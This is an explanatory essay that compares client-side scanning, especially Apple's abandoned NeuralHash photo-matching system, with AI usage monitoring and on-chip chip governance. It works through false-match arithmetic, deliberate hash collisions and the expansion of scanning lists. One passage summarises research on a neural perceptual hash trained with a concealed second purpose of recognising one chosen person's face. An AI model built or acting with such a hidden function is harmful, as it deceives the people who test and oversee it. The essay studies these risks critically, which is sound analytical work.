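# Can AI usage monitoring and on-chip governance avoid the failures of client-side scanning?

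## What client-side scanning is and which AI proposals resemble it

Client-side scanning is software on a user's own device (the "client", such as a phone or laptop) that checks content against a list or classifier and can report what it finds to someone else. Governments and some companies have proposed it mainly to find images of child sexual abuse in services whose operators cannot read users' messages. Apple announced such a system in August 2021 and later dropped it. By late November 2026, negotiators on the EU's proposed law against child sexual abuse had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from its scope, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, said the same month that it has no power to make companies scan personal devices, as Martin reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning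 out of new child safety rules* (2026).

Two kinds of AI oversight raise design problems similar to those of client-side scanning. Usage monitoring is automated and human review of what people ask an AI system to do and what it answers. On-chip governance uses features in or around AI chips to verify or enforce rules about where the chips run and what their owners do with them. Supporters of both hope for a check that looks for one narrow thing and leaves everything else alone. Supporters of client-side scanning hoped for the same, so its record is useful evidence about these proposals.

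### How scanning gets round encryption

Messages between two phones normally travel through the messaging company's servers, and without special protection the company can read and search them. End-to-end encryption is encryption that only the sender's and recipient's devices can undo. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Each user's device creates a secret key and keeps it. The sender's device scrambles the message for the recipient, the company passes the scrambled version along, and the recipient's device uses its key to restore the original. A hacker in the company's network, a curious employee or a government that demands the data gets only scrambled text.

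The guarantee covers more than keeping others from reading the message. In the formal definition, an outsider who has the scrambled text and knows the message's length cannot guess any function of the original noticeably better than chance. The outsider must not learn even the first letter, or whether the message contains a given word. A scan computes such a function, f(m), which is 1 if the message m matches something on a list and 0 if it does not. A service that learns f(m) therefore learns something that end-to-end encryption is supposed to withhold. Reporting only the matches does not fully solve this, because the service can infer that f(m) = 0 when it receives no report. The common assurance that scanning leaves the encryption untouched is true of the mathematics, but the user still loses part of the guarantee. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services*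 (2024) calls the assurance misleading.

Encryption protects a message only while it travels between devices. Portnoy and Klosowski point out in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026) that nothing guarantees what happens to the message on the phone once it arrives. Client-side scanning examines messages on the device, outside that protection. Paul Rosenzweig called this "going around" encryption in an early analysis for Lawfare, *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning*.

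The main technical study, *Bugs in our Pockets* by Abelson, Anderson and twelve other computer scientists and security specialists (2021), compares scanning on a server with scanning on a device. On a server, the company picks a matching method and gives it to a curator, an organisation that may lawfully hold abuse images, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. The curator returns a list of codes for known images. When users upload content, the server compares it with the list, and human reviewers may look at suspected matches before the company reports them. Client-side scanning moves the list and the comparison to the user's device, with the list arriving in an ordinary software update. A second automated check on the server, and perhaps a human review, would probably follow.

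Moving scanning onto the device is a bigger change than it looks. Software on the device can reach material that the user never meant to send to anyone, such as private notes. The company can no longer compare content across millions of accounts, which is how spam filters become reliable. It also has to put part of its detection method on the devices of the people it is trying to catch. Unlike antivirus software, which searches a device on its owner's behalf, client-side scanning works against the owner. The later journal version of *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) adds that the user of a keyboard app has to trust its maker, while the user of a scanned phone also has to trust everyone who supplies material for the list.

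Depending on the design, the software reports a match to the police, the service, a child's parent, or only the user, who sees a warning. In the mildest version that Rosenzweig considers, the software only refuses to send the image. The Internet Society also describes a split design in which the phone computes a code for each image and a server does the matching. This reduces the phone's work, but the server then receives information about innocent images too.

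### Hashes and classifiers

Some scanners recognise content by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from data. A cryptographic hash changes completely if any bit of the data changes, so it identifies only exact copies and would miss a resized photograph. Image scanners need perceptual hashes, which give similar-looking images the same or nearly the same code. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash are examples. A company can hold a list of these codes without holding the images themselves, which are illegal to possess in many countries.

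Perceptual hashes are useful because they can match different versions of one photograph, but the same tolerance creates some risk that they will match two unrelated photographs. A collision occurs when two different items get the same hash. Designers of cryptographic hashes try to make collisions practically impossible to find, whereas designers of perceptual hashes want versions of the same photograph to collide. The Internet Society therefore warns against citing the strength of cryptographic hashes as evidence that image matching is reliable.

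A classifier is a model that learns from examples of innocent and targeted content and then judges material it has not seen before. Hash matching finds only close copies of known images, so detecting new images or filtering text requires a classifier. In November 2026, OpenAI released one for abuse images that scores each unfamiliar image to guide human reviewers. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), the classifier flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while catching the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive.

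The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that a detector wrongly flags. Even a tiny rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alerts when a detector scans many innocent items. The Internet Society gives the example of a 0.01% error rate across a billion messages, which would produce 100,000 extra alerts for people to check. It expects the rate to be higher for new images than for known ones, and higher still for conversations that suggest an adult is grooming a child. Text is hard to scan because the same words can have innocent uses. Europol, the EU's police agency, has used a list of about 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. Abelson and colleagues expect that scanning everybody's phone for such words would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers.

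Usage monitoring is mostly at this difficult end, because requests for help with a crime have no fixed wording to put on a list. A chip's location can be measured incorrectly, but nobody has to interpret its meaning.

### Three places for AI oversight

Most usage monitoring happens on the AI company's servers. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the text goes to OpenAI's systems, where the model has to process it in readable form to answer. Because an AI company is the intended recipient of the text, while a messaging company only carries messages between other people, its monitoring doesn't have to bypass encryption. OpenAI's monitoring is ordinary server-side scanning with a longer list of targets. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, blocklists of known abuse material from outside organisations, and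 human review.

That could change. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a long-term plan to make conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI, alongside fully automated detection that may pass serious cases to a small human team. The two aims conflict in the way f(m) describes, because whenever the detector escalates a case, someone outside the conversation learns something about it.

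Monitoring can also run on equipment that the user controls. The clearest case would be an AI model that runs entirely on a laptop or phone. It might be an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own hardware. No company sees what passes between that model and its user, so a built-in check that reported to an outsider would be client-side scanning in the full sense. OpenAI has previewed a less drastic version. In August 2026 it described Private Safety Processing, a system for business customers whose agreements rule out the usual retention of their data. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says that the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, while automated systems look for patterns of misuse across related requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that these systems return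 "limited safety signals" and do not reveal prompts or responses. The customers are businesses that chose the service rather than members of the public with phones, but the flow of information is otherwise very close to Apple's idea, in which software examines content that stays with its owner and sends out a narrow report.

On-chip governance puts the check in the data centre's hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines a hardware-enabled mechanism as a feature that serves an AI policy goal through functions in the hardware that develops and runs AI systems. The feature can sit in the AI chip, a network card or a switch, and some versions may need only new firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip and that its maker can usually update. Proposed mechanisms include ones that report where a chip is, how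 many chips are working together or how much computation a job used, and ones that stop a chip from running without a licence. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, has a broader definition of a "chip security mechanism", which also includes physical measures such as on-site audits (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Congress was still considering the bill in November 2026, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

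Chip reports would give their recipients information they don't have now. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that exporters and officials have no reliable way to know who holds an AI chip after it leaves the country. In this respect, on-chip governance resembles client-side scanning more than monitoring on a company's own servers does.

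| Where the check runs | Who owns the equipment | Who can already see the content | What the system checks | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phone, for private messages (client-side scanning) | The user | Sender and recipient | Images or text | The service, the police or a parent, depending on the design |
| The AI company's servers | The AI company or its cloud provider | The AI company | Requests and answers | The company's reviewers, and in some cases the authorities |
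| The user's device or a customer's own infrastructure | The user or business customer | The user or business customer | Requests and answers, or patterns across them | The AI company, perhaps only as a limited signal |
| A chip in a data centre | A cloud company, AI developer or other buyer | Whoever runs the job, and sometimes the data centre's operator | Location, amount of computation, connections to other chips, licence | The chipmaker, a government or an auditor |

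### Questions from the scanning record

Abelson and colleagues ask who chooses what a scan looks for, what stops others from adding targets, who learns of a match, and whether detection still works under deliberate attack. These questions apply to AI with little change, and the political record adds another about consent.

- Does it flag the innocent? Hashes and classifiers both do at some rate, and wide deployment multiplies the errors.
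- Can the guilty avoid it? If determined offenders can, the system mostly searches everyone else.
- Can someone change its purpose unseen? Scope expansion, the use of a monitoring system beyond its original purpose, may take only a new list.
- Can outsiders check it? Nobody can publish a list of abuse images for inspection, so users have to take its contents on trust.
- Does it open a new way in for attackers? Software with deep access and remote updates is an attractive target.
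- Will the equipment's owners accept it? If they will not, the system needs compulsion, and hardware or software that resists its own owner.

From 2009, the Chinese authorities required all PCs sold in the country to include a program called Green Dam, which Abelson and colleagues count as the first client-side scanning at scale. Its backers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. A flaw in its code also allowed any website a user visited to take over the PC.

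### Where the comparison may mislead

A phone contains its owner's private data, while an AI chip usually sits in a company's server rack. Abelson and colleagues treat this kind of difference as decisive because they distinguish clients from servers by whether a system is meant to be a private space, whatever the hardware. A file server in someone's home counts as a client, and a public blog counts as a server even if its author hosts it at home. Their central objection is that client-side scanning searches the private spaces of a whole population without a warrant or any suspicion.

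Chip controls need not do that. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule covering only those chips would exclude almost every personal device, and a report that a chip is in Malaysia doesn't reveal anyone's conversations. The owners may also benefit. CNAS proposes exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions, which would let their makers sell to more customers. Client-side scanning gives a phone's owner no comparable benefit.

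The contrast holds only while the mechanism reports on the machine. Chips in a rack also process the conversations of everyone who uses the services running on them, so a feature that reported on content would intrude on those users' private lives. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could help governments increase surveillance. CNAS classes both Apple's Secure Enclave and the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip as hardware-enabled mechanisms. The Secure Enclave protects the customer's device, while the Clipper chip had a built-in backdoor that let officials read private data.

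Monitoring on a company's servers can also intrude on users, even though the company owns the machines and users accept its terms when they sign up. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* acknowledges that people increasingly bring AI systems "sensitive questions and private concerns", and likens the protection these conversations need to legal privilege. If OpenAI is right about how people use ChatGPT, a chat window is a private space by Abelson and colleagues' test, and monitoring it intrudes on users in much the same way as scanning their phones.

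## Apple's photo-matching system and its false matches

Apple's 2021 system is a well-documented attempt to build a scanner that almost never flags innocent people. Apple published the design, the cryptography and the results of its own tests. Abelson and colleagues opposed the system but praised Apple for making the design public. Apple announced its plans on 5 August 2021, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021). Eight days later it added a threat model, which sets out what might go wrong with a system and what should prevent it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021).

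The check covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, and looked only for copies of known abuse images. Users could disable it by turning off iCloud Photos. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) contrasts this approach with that of competitors that scan every photo in their customers' cloud storage.

### From photo to report

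The process starts with NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash, which uses a neural network to turn each photo into a 96-bit code. A copy that has been resized, cropped slightly or turned black and white should get the same code, according to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021). NeuralHash isn't a classifier, and Apple didn't train it on abuse images.

The phone would compare the code with a list of codes computed by child-safety organisations. In its threat model, Apple (2021) promised to use only codes that at least two organisations under different governments had supplied. The list would be built into the operating system in a blinded form, which the phone could use for matching but could not read.

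The blinding relies on private set intersection, a method for finding which items two lists share without revealing the rest. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, set out the mathematics. Apple's server picks a secret number α. It converts each listed code x into a point H(x) on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a number is easy and working out the number afterwards is practically impossible. The phone receives αH(x) for every listed code, along with L = αG, where G is a public reference point. To process a photo with code y, the phone takes the list entry P from the place where y would be, picks two random numbers β and γ, and computes

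Q = βH(y) + γG and S = βP + γL.

The phone then encrypts its result with a key made from S and sends it with Q. If the photo is on the list, P equals αH(y), so S equals αQ. The server has α, so it can compute S from Q and decrypt the result. If the photo isn't on the list, S looks random to the server and decryption fails. The phone doesn't have α and can't tell whether the photo matched.

Apple calls the encrypted package a safety voucher, and the phone uploads one with every photo. The voucher contains the photo's code and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. A second layer of encryption protects these contents even when the photo matches.

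The phone splits the key to the second layer into shares and puts one share in each voucher. If the key were the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, each share would be a point on that line. One point would leave every height possible, but two would determine the line and reveal the key. More complicated curves need more points, so Apple could choose a curve that its server could reconstruct only after an account had passed a threshold of about 30 matches.

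Once an account passed the threshold, the server could open the matching vouchers and obtain the low-resolution copies. It would then check the copies with a second perceptual hash, which was separate from NeuralHash and not public. If that hash confirmed the matches, Apple's reviewers would look at the copies. If the reviewers saw abuse images, they would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which works with the police. The user could appeal to get the account back.

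Even below the threshold, Apple's servers could identify photos that were not on the list, so Apple's statement that they would "learn nothing about any of the user's photos" was slightly too strong. In the protocol of Bhowmick and colleagues, the vouchers for those photos fail to open when they reach the server. The remaining vouchers are either real matches or synthetic ones, which the phone mixes in so that Apple can't count the real matches. The server can't see any picture or be sure of any single match, but it can tell which vouchers might be matches. Bhowmick and colleagues knew of protocols that would hide this too, but these didn't meet Apple's limits on communication and performance.

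### The arithmetic of 30 matches

Apple tested NeuralHash by comparing 100 million photographs that were not abuse images with the codes from the National Center's collection, and found three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography produced none. To set the number of matches needed to flag an account, Apple assumed a much worse error rate of one photo in a million. It chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion, and expected to start at 30 matches.

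Apple's figures are mostly right but need small corrections. Apple described its safety margin as two orders of magnitude, but its planning figure of one in a million is about 33 times the measured rate, not 100 times. The threat model applies the one-in-a-trillion limit to each account without naming a period, whereas Apple's two documents for the public apply it per year. The pornography test was also too small to support the planning figure by itself, because zero errors in 500,000 images is consistent with a true rate as high as six in a million.

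None of this threatens the threshold, as the arithmetic shows. Suppose a library has N photos, each with the same small chance p of a false match, and one photo's error makes another's no more likely. The number of false matches X then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare events, with mean λ = Np. The chance of at least k false matches is

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

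For someone with 100,000 photos, Apple's pessimistic p of one in a million gives λ = 0.1. The chance of at least one false match is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, so if Apple had acted on single matches, it would have wrongly flagged about 95,000 of every million users with libraries that size. Requiring two matches cuts the chance to about 0.5%, requiring eight cuts it to below one in a trillion, and requiring 30 cuts it to roughly 3 in 10^63.

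Apple set the threshold at 30 matches, when eight would have been enough, because it assumed that every library was larger than the largest one it stored. A threshold of 30 gives a one-in-a-trillion risk when the expected number of false matches (λ) is close to 6, which at Apple's assumed error rate means a library of about six million photos. For a person with 100,000 photos, the error rate would have to reach about one in 17,000, some 2,000 times what Apple measured, before the risk exceeded one in a trillion. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports that Apple has 1.5 billion users. If the one-in-a-trillion figure held for all of them, Apple would wrongly flag about one account every 600 years.

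### Errors that come in groups

The calculation depends on false matches being independent, but similar pictures tend to get the same code. If a parent takes 40 nearly identical shots of a child on a swing and one falsely matches the list, many of the others probably will too. The threshold doesn't screen out these repeats, because Bhowmick and colleagues count photo identifiers, and two photos with the same code can have different identifiers. The 40 shots could therefore count as 40 matches.

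As a rough example, suppose a library of 100,000 photos includes 100 bursts, each with more than 30 shots that all get the same code. One falsely matching burst is enough to pass the threshold. If each burst has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the library's chance of passing the threshold is about one in 10,000. At the rate Apple measured, it is about three in a million. The real risk is probably lower, because the shots in a burst won't all get exactly the same code. Still, both figures are so far above one in a trillion that the threshold can't be giving as much protection as the simple formula suggests. Apple's threat model doesn't work through this case.

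The same problem affects any monitor that requires several alerts before acting. A crime novelist who drafts scenes with a chatbot may set off the same false alarm every evening, and counting the alarms only makes the novelist look more suspicious. Location reports from AI chips in one data centre could also all be wrong at once if the chips share a network connection.

Error rates may also differ between kinds of photo. Sarah Jamie Lewis of Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that Apple had disclosed almost nothing about its test photos, and that a general-purpose image hash does not necessarily treat all images uniformly. The rate for some subjects could be much higher than the average of three in 100 million.

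On 19 August 2021 Brad Dwyer, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, reported a search of 1.43 million pictures from ImageNet, a public research collection. The search found 595 collisions, in which files that were not exact duplicates had the same NeuralHash. In nearly all of these, NeuralHash was working as intended, because the pictures were versions of each other with a new watermark, a different size or a small crop. Only two pairs showed different things: a nail and a ski, and a hatchet and a nematode worm. All four objects were on plain backgrounds, which fits the warning in Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* that these hashes compare how images look, not what they depict. Dwyer thought that NeuralHash performed better than expected and that Apple's error rate was plausible.

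NeuralHash did worse on faces. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 paper from KU Leuven in Belgium, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran it on 202,599 photos of celebrities. The first accidental collision took about 70,000 images, whereas with an ideal 96-bit hash it should take about 2^48, or 280 trillion. The full set contained 12 colliding pairs of different pictures, and heavy blurring raised the number of collisions to 270. A comparison set of pictures without people had no collisions.

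The false matches occur because portraits resemble each other, so their codes fall in a small part of the available range. In a good hash, each of the 96 binary digits is a one about half the time and is independent of the others. For face photos, 30 of the digits were ones less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and many pairs of digits tended to agree or disagree. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculate that for faces NeuralHash is only as good as an ideal hash of about 31 digits. Apple reproduced all of their results.

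They also project that in a collection of 100 million face photos, about 5% would share a code with some different photo. This doesn't contradict Apple's three in 100 million, because Apple compared photos with a fixed list, while the projection is for matches among the photos themselves. It is fairer to compare collision rates per pair of pictures. Dwyer found two collisions in about a trillion pairs, and the celebrity photos produced 12 in about 20 billion. Faces collided around 300 times as often, though a ratio based on so few collisions is very rough.

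The effect on an iPhone owner depends on the length of Apple's list, and Dwyer could find no published figure. In the worst case, the owner's 100,000 photos and everything on the list would be portraits like these. With 100,000 entries on the list, the owner would average about six false matches, far short of the 30 needed to flag an account. With a million entries, the average would be about 60, and Apple's server would flag nearly every such account. Real libraries are more varied, and Apple's own test is decent evidence that ordinary photos produce fewer false matches than this. But outsiders couldn't estimate the risk to people with unusual libraries without knowing the list's length.

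### False matches made on purpose

The formula also applies only when nobody is trying to cause false matches. If someone can make them at will, the number in an account depends on how many that person makes, and reaching a threshold of 30 takes only somewhat more work than reaching a threshold of one.

On 18 August 2021, 13 days after Apple's announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction of NeuralHash, which was already present in iPhone software. Within hours, Cory Cornelius had constructed a collision, two different images with the same code, according to press reports collected by Tsai (2021).

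This proved that people could produce collisions deliberately, but not that they could frame an iPhone owner. Framing someone would take images that matched entries on Apple's list, which blinding kept unreadable. But Roboflow reported a day later that the artificial images had already become much better, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite later work in which researchers altered pictures, without visible damage, to make them collide with other images.

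According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), Apple told the news site Motherboard in reply that Ygvar had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash rather than the final one. Apple also pointed to the second hash on its servers and to human review, which would catch any false matches that got past the threshold.

The point about versions was weak. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected that if collisions existed for this function, "they'll exist in the system Apple eventually activates." Apple never activated the system, so nobody could check that directly. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took their copy of NeuralHash from a later iPhone release and found very similar rates of accidental collision in a newer version that appeared on Macs in early 2024.

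The second hash was a better answer, because an image made to fool NeuralHash would not automatically fool a different algorithm, and an attacker who can't examine that algorithm has little information for designing an image to fool it. Apple's threat model of 13 August already included the second hash and gave deliberately altered images as the reason for it, so Schneier's complaint in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that Apple "never seemed to consider the adversarial context" of the whole system is unfair on this point. But nobody else could examine the second algorithm either. The threat model gives no error rate for the second hash, and describes it as independent without showing that it would avoid NeuralHash's mistakes. Dwyer worried that the system's resistance to attack might depend on keeping the list and the server's algorithm secret.

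Human review is the strongest part of the reply to concerns about false reports to the police. A reviewer who opens a flagged account and finds skis and hatchets will not report it. Nicholas Weaver, another security researcher, told Motherboard that attackers could do little more than "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until Apple filtered them out. Eric Rescorla reached a similar view in *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on his blog Educated Guesswork. His answer was "Not much". Collisions in a perceptual hash were expected, and Apple had planned for them.

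Even so, the promise in this reply is weaker than the original one. The one-in-a-trillion figure was the chance that Apple would wrongly flag an account at all, before any employee looked at it. Human review can't restore that figure, because the review itself intrudes on privacy by letting a stranger at Apple look at copies of someone's private photos. Review can only keep innocent people from being reported. Apple promised this without qualification, for errors and attacks alike, but no calculation supports the promise. It depends on employees judging low-resolution copies correctly every time, which is easy for a picture of a ski and harder for an intimate photo of a young-looking adult.

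### Missed matches

The second hash and the reviewers can reject false matches, but they can't recover an image that NeuralHash missed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified at least 4,629 images in the celebrity set that duplicated or closely resembled another image and should have shared its code. NeuralHash failed to match about two thirds of them. When they blurred only the faces, as people who share abuse images sometimes do to hide a perpetrator's identity, NeuralHash missed more than three quarters. They counted only identical codes as matches, and Apple's design may also have accepted nearly identical ones. Accepting those would catch more copies but also produce more false matches.

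A threshold increases the effect of these misses. If NeuralHash matches one altered copy in three, a collection needs about 90 altered copies to produce 30 matches. To protect innocent users, Apple accepted that some smaller collections would go undetected.

Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which hundreds of technology companies use, has the same trade-off. It produces longer codes and treats two images as a match if the difference between their codes is within a set limit. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested two limits that earlier researchers had recommended. With the stricter limit, PhotoDNA produced one false pair among the celebrity photos but missed 24% of the similar images. With the looser limit, it produced 32 false pairs and missed 18%. In 2023 the European Commission put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that figure to a 2019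 report by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, and found no explanation of how he had arrived at it.

These results come from celebrity portraits, and the rates for real abuse images may be lower. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold such images for a way to run tests on them, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. The errors they measured were accidental, but later studies found that perceptual hashes are also easy to evade deliberately, so a scanner built on them works best against people who don't try to evade it.

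## Fears of wider use and the loss of support for scanning

Apple's threshold and human reviewers were meant to catch false matches on innocent photos, but they gave much less protection if the list itself contained the wrong images. If someone had added a protest photo to the list, the system would have correctly matched it on every phone that held it. Critics worried about this at least as much as about false matches, and Apple later gave a similar concern as a reason not to scan.

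### A change of list is a change of purpose

Abelson and colleagues point out that the scanning software on a phone consists of a matching method and a list. The method is not specific to child abuse and checks each photo in the same way whatever the list contains, so replacing the list gives the same program a different purpose.

A new list would come in an update, so the phone's owner could notice its arrival. But Apple's blinding made all entries unreadable to the phone, so the owner couldn't tell whether the new ones were abuse images or photographs of a dissident. A government that wanted to find dissidents might only need to get pictures of protest leaders onto the list.

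Better engineering can't simply remove this secrecy. Publishing the images would harm the victims again, and even the codes can reveal what the images show. Abelson and colleagues cite a demonstration that PhotoDNA codes can be turned back into tiny grey pictures, some of them clear enough to identify a person. So outsiders can hardly ever inspect the list of child abuse images, although finding such images is the strongest case for scanning.

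Other settings could change too. Apple's scanner covered only photos on their way to iCloud, but extending it to photos that never leave the phone would have been a small change, and so would lowering the threshold of 30 matches. Some of the pressure Abelson and colleagues expect is ordinary. A court might order the blocking of intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners might then ask for their works to be blocked too. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children also looks for missing children, so it might want face recognition.

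Building a scanner into iPhones would make wider surveillance cheaper and harder to detect. One objection is that the scanner gives a government no new power, because Apple can already send any software it likes to every iPhone, and a government that could force Apple to extend a scanner could also force it to write one. This is partly right, but a new scanner takes engineers months to build, Apple can fight the order in court, and outside researchers can find the new code, as one found NeuralHash. Adding entries to an existing list costs almost nothing, and researchers who examined the phone would see only more unreadable entries. Abelson and colleagues point out that democracies restrain surveillance partly by keeping it expensive; the average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020.

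Some surveillance systems stay narrow. Abelson and colleagues mention speed cameras that detect only speeding vehicles at one location, copiers that refuse to copy banknotes, and police interfaces in mobile networks that support only a limited number of wiretaps. The equipment imposes much of the limit in these cases. A scanner that accepts any list of content to search for has no such limit. Designers of AI chips face a similar choice between a fixed measurement and firmware that accepts new instructions.

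### A hash with a second purpose

The matching method could be compromised as well as the list of images it checks against. A modern perceptual hash is a neural network with up to millions of parameters, and its behaviour comes from training that outsiders don't see. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained one that found copies of known images and also recognised the face of one chosen person. It identified that person 67% of the time and was no worse at finding copies. It didn't flag other people's faces, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the second purpose.

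Inspecting the list therefore cannot settle the matter, because the scanner could still be looking for a particular person even if every image on the list was illegal. An inspector would also have to examine the model, and hidden functions are hard to find even in ordinary code. Abelson and colleagues retell a story about an expert team at the US National Security Agency that could not find the traps an engineer had hidden in a program of fewer than 3,000 lines.

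The experiment doesn't show that any real scanner had a hidden purpose. It also assumes that the attacker supplies the model and later receives the flagged pictures. A government that required companies to use its own scanning tool might be able to do both, but a foreign agency putting pressure on Apple probably couldn't. Apple's design would also have made the attack harder. At a detection rate of 67%, a phone would need about 45 pictures of the person, on average, to reach 30 matches. The second hash on Apple's servers might then reject them, and if it didn't, a reviewer would see ordinary photos instead of abuse images. The hidden purpose would stay secret only if the reviewers were part of the scheme or had been removed from the process.

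### Safeguards against a changed list

Apple's main technical safeguard was to require every entry to come from at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. Abelson and colleagues accept that the rule makes an attack harder, but object that Apple would have to keep enforcing it under pressure and that governments can work together. If Russia and Belarus both submitted a list, Apple would have to accept it or redefine what counts as a separate jurisdiction.

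The rule works best when the two organisations are unlikely to go wrong together, just as the threshold works best when false matches are independent. The natural first pair was the National Center in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, whose governments cooperate closely on intelligence. An audit of the rule could have shown users that neither organisation had added an entry on its own, but not what the shared entries depicted.

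Apple also planned to publish a cryptographic hash of the whole blinded list so that owners could check that their phones carried the same list as everyone else's. This would protect against a special list for one journalist or one country, but not against a bad list sent to everyone.

Apple promised in 2021 to refuse any government's demand to scan for anything other than child abuse images. Its record of resisting governments is mixed. It strongly resisted US government demands over iPhone security in 2016. But Abelson and colleagues note that it moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company's control, and removed a voting app linked to the opposition politician Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. They expect companies to comply in practice with the demands of countries where they have large sales or staff. The scanner would also have weakened Apple's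 position in any dispute, because Apple could no longer have told a court that it lacked the means to search people's phones, only that it didn't want to use them.

Cryptographers have tried to replace such promises with proofs. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three checks for systems like Apple's, and they describe the checks as practical and efficient.

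- Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, and anyone can verify the certificate. This proves that the named groups approved these entries, but the public still has to trust the groups' judgement and honesty.
- The operator can prove that a particular lawful item is not on the list, without revealing what is on it. Someone could ask about a famous protest photograph and get a reliable answer. The proof covers only the items people think to ask about, and a hidden target is likely to be one that nobody has thought of.
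- Users eventually learn of false matches on their own content. This can expose a mistake or an abuse, but only after someone has already been flagged.

Of these, the proof that an item is absent seems to me the most useful against extending scanning to political content, because the pictures a government would most want to suppress are often well known.

But certifying the list would not catch a model like the one Jain and colleagues trained, where the second purpose is built into the hash function. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it.

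### Expansion observed and expansion predicted

Apple's system never ran, so nobody knows whether its list would have grown beyond abuse images. Predictions about this rely on evidence of varying quality from other systems.

Green Dam, the Chinese filter program, is the closest case because it searched people's own computers for political terms. But it is stronger evidence that a scanning program's stated purpose can be false than that its use gradually expands. It is also weak evidence of what happens where courts and newspapers can challenge a government.

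American phone records are a better example of expansion in a democracy. Abelson and colleagues recall that officials interpreted the USA PATRIOT Act, a counter-terrorism law, as permitting the bulk collection of records of domestic calls. This reinterpretation needed no new law. Officials could expand a power to scan phones in the same way, but collecting call records is different from scanning phones, so the comparison supports the fear without proving it.

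There is also plenty of evidence that governments want wider scanning. The EU's early discussions of scanning covered terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. A document from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, sets a goal of using AI to find possible grooming in messages and chat rooms, and to analyse seized and intercepted material. Abelson and colleagues infer from this that the filter in a phone would look for more than illegal pictures, though the passages they quote don't mention phones.

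Some governments would therefore very likely have asked Apple to widen its list. It is much less clear that Apple would have agreed, or that it could have kept the change secret for long. The critics' argument holds even if both points are uncertain, because a scanner on more than a billion devices would be hard to withdraw once a government relied on it.

### Apple abandons the plan

Support for Apple's system fell away within weeks. More than 90 civil-society organisations asked the company to drop it, and researchers published the artificial NeuralHash collisions. On 3 September 2021, less than a month after the announcement, Apple said it would take more time to collect opinions and make improvements. In December 2021 it removed references to the system from its child-safety page but said its plans had not changed. In December 2022 it told *Wired* it had dropped the plan. On the same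 day it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos, the service the scanner would have searched.

Apple gave its fullest explanation in August 2023, after a child-safety group called the Heat Initiative pressed it to scan iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He added that searching for one type of content would make bulk surveillance possible and could lead to demands to search other encrypted systems. Two years earlier, Apple had argued that its design and its promise to refuse government demands were enough to prevent such wider use.

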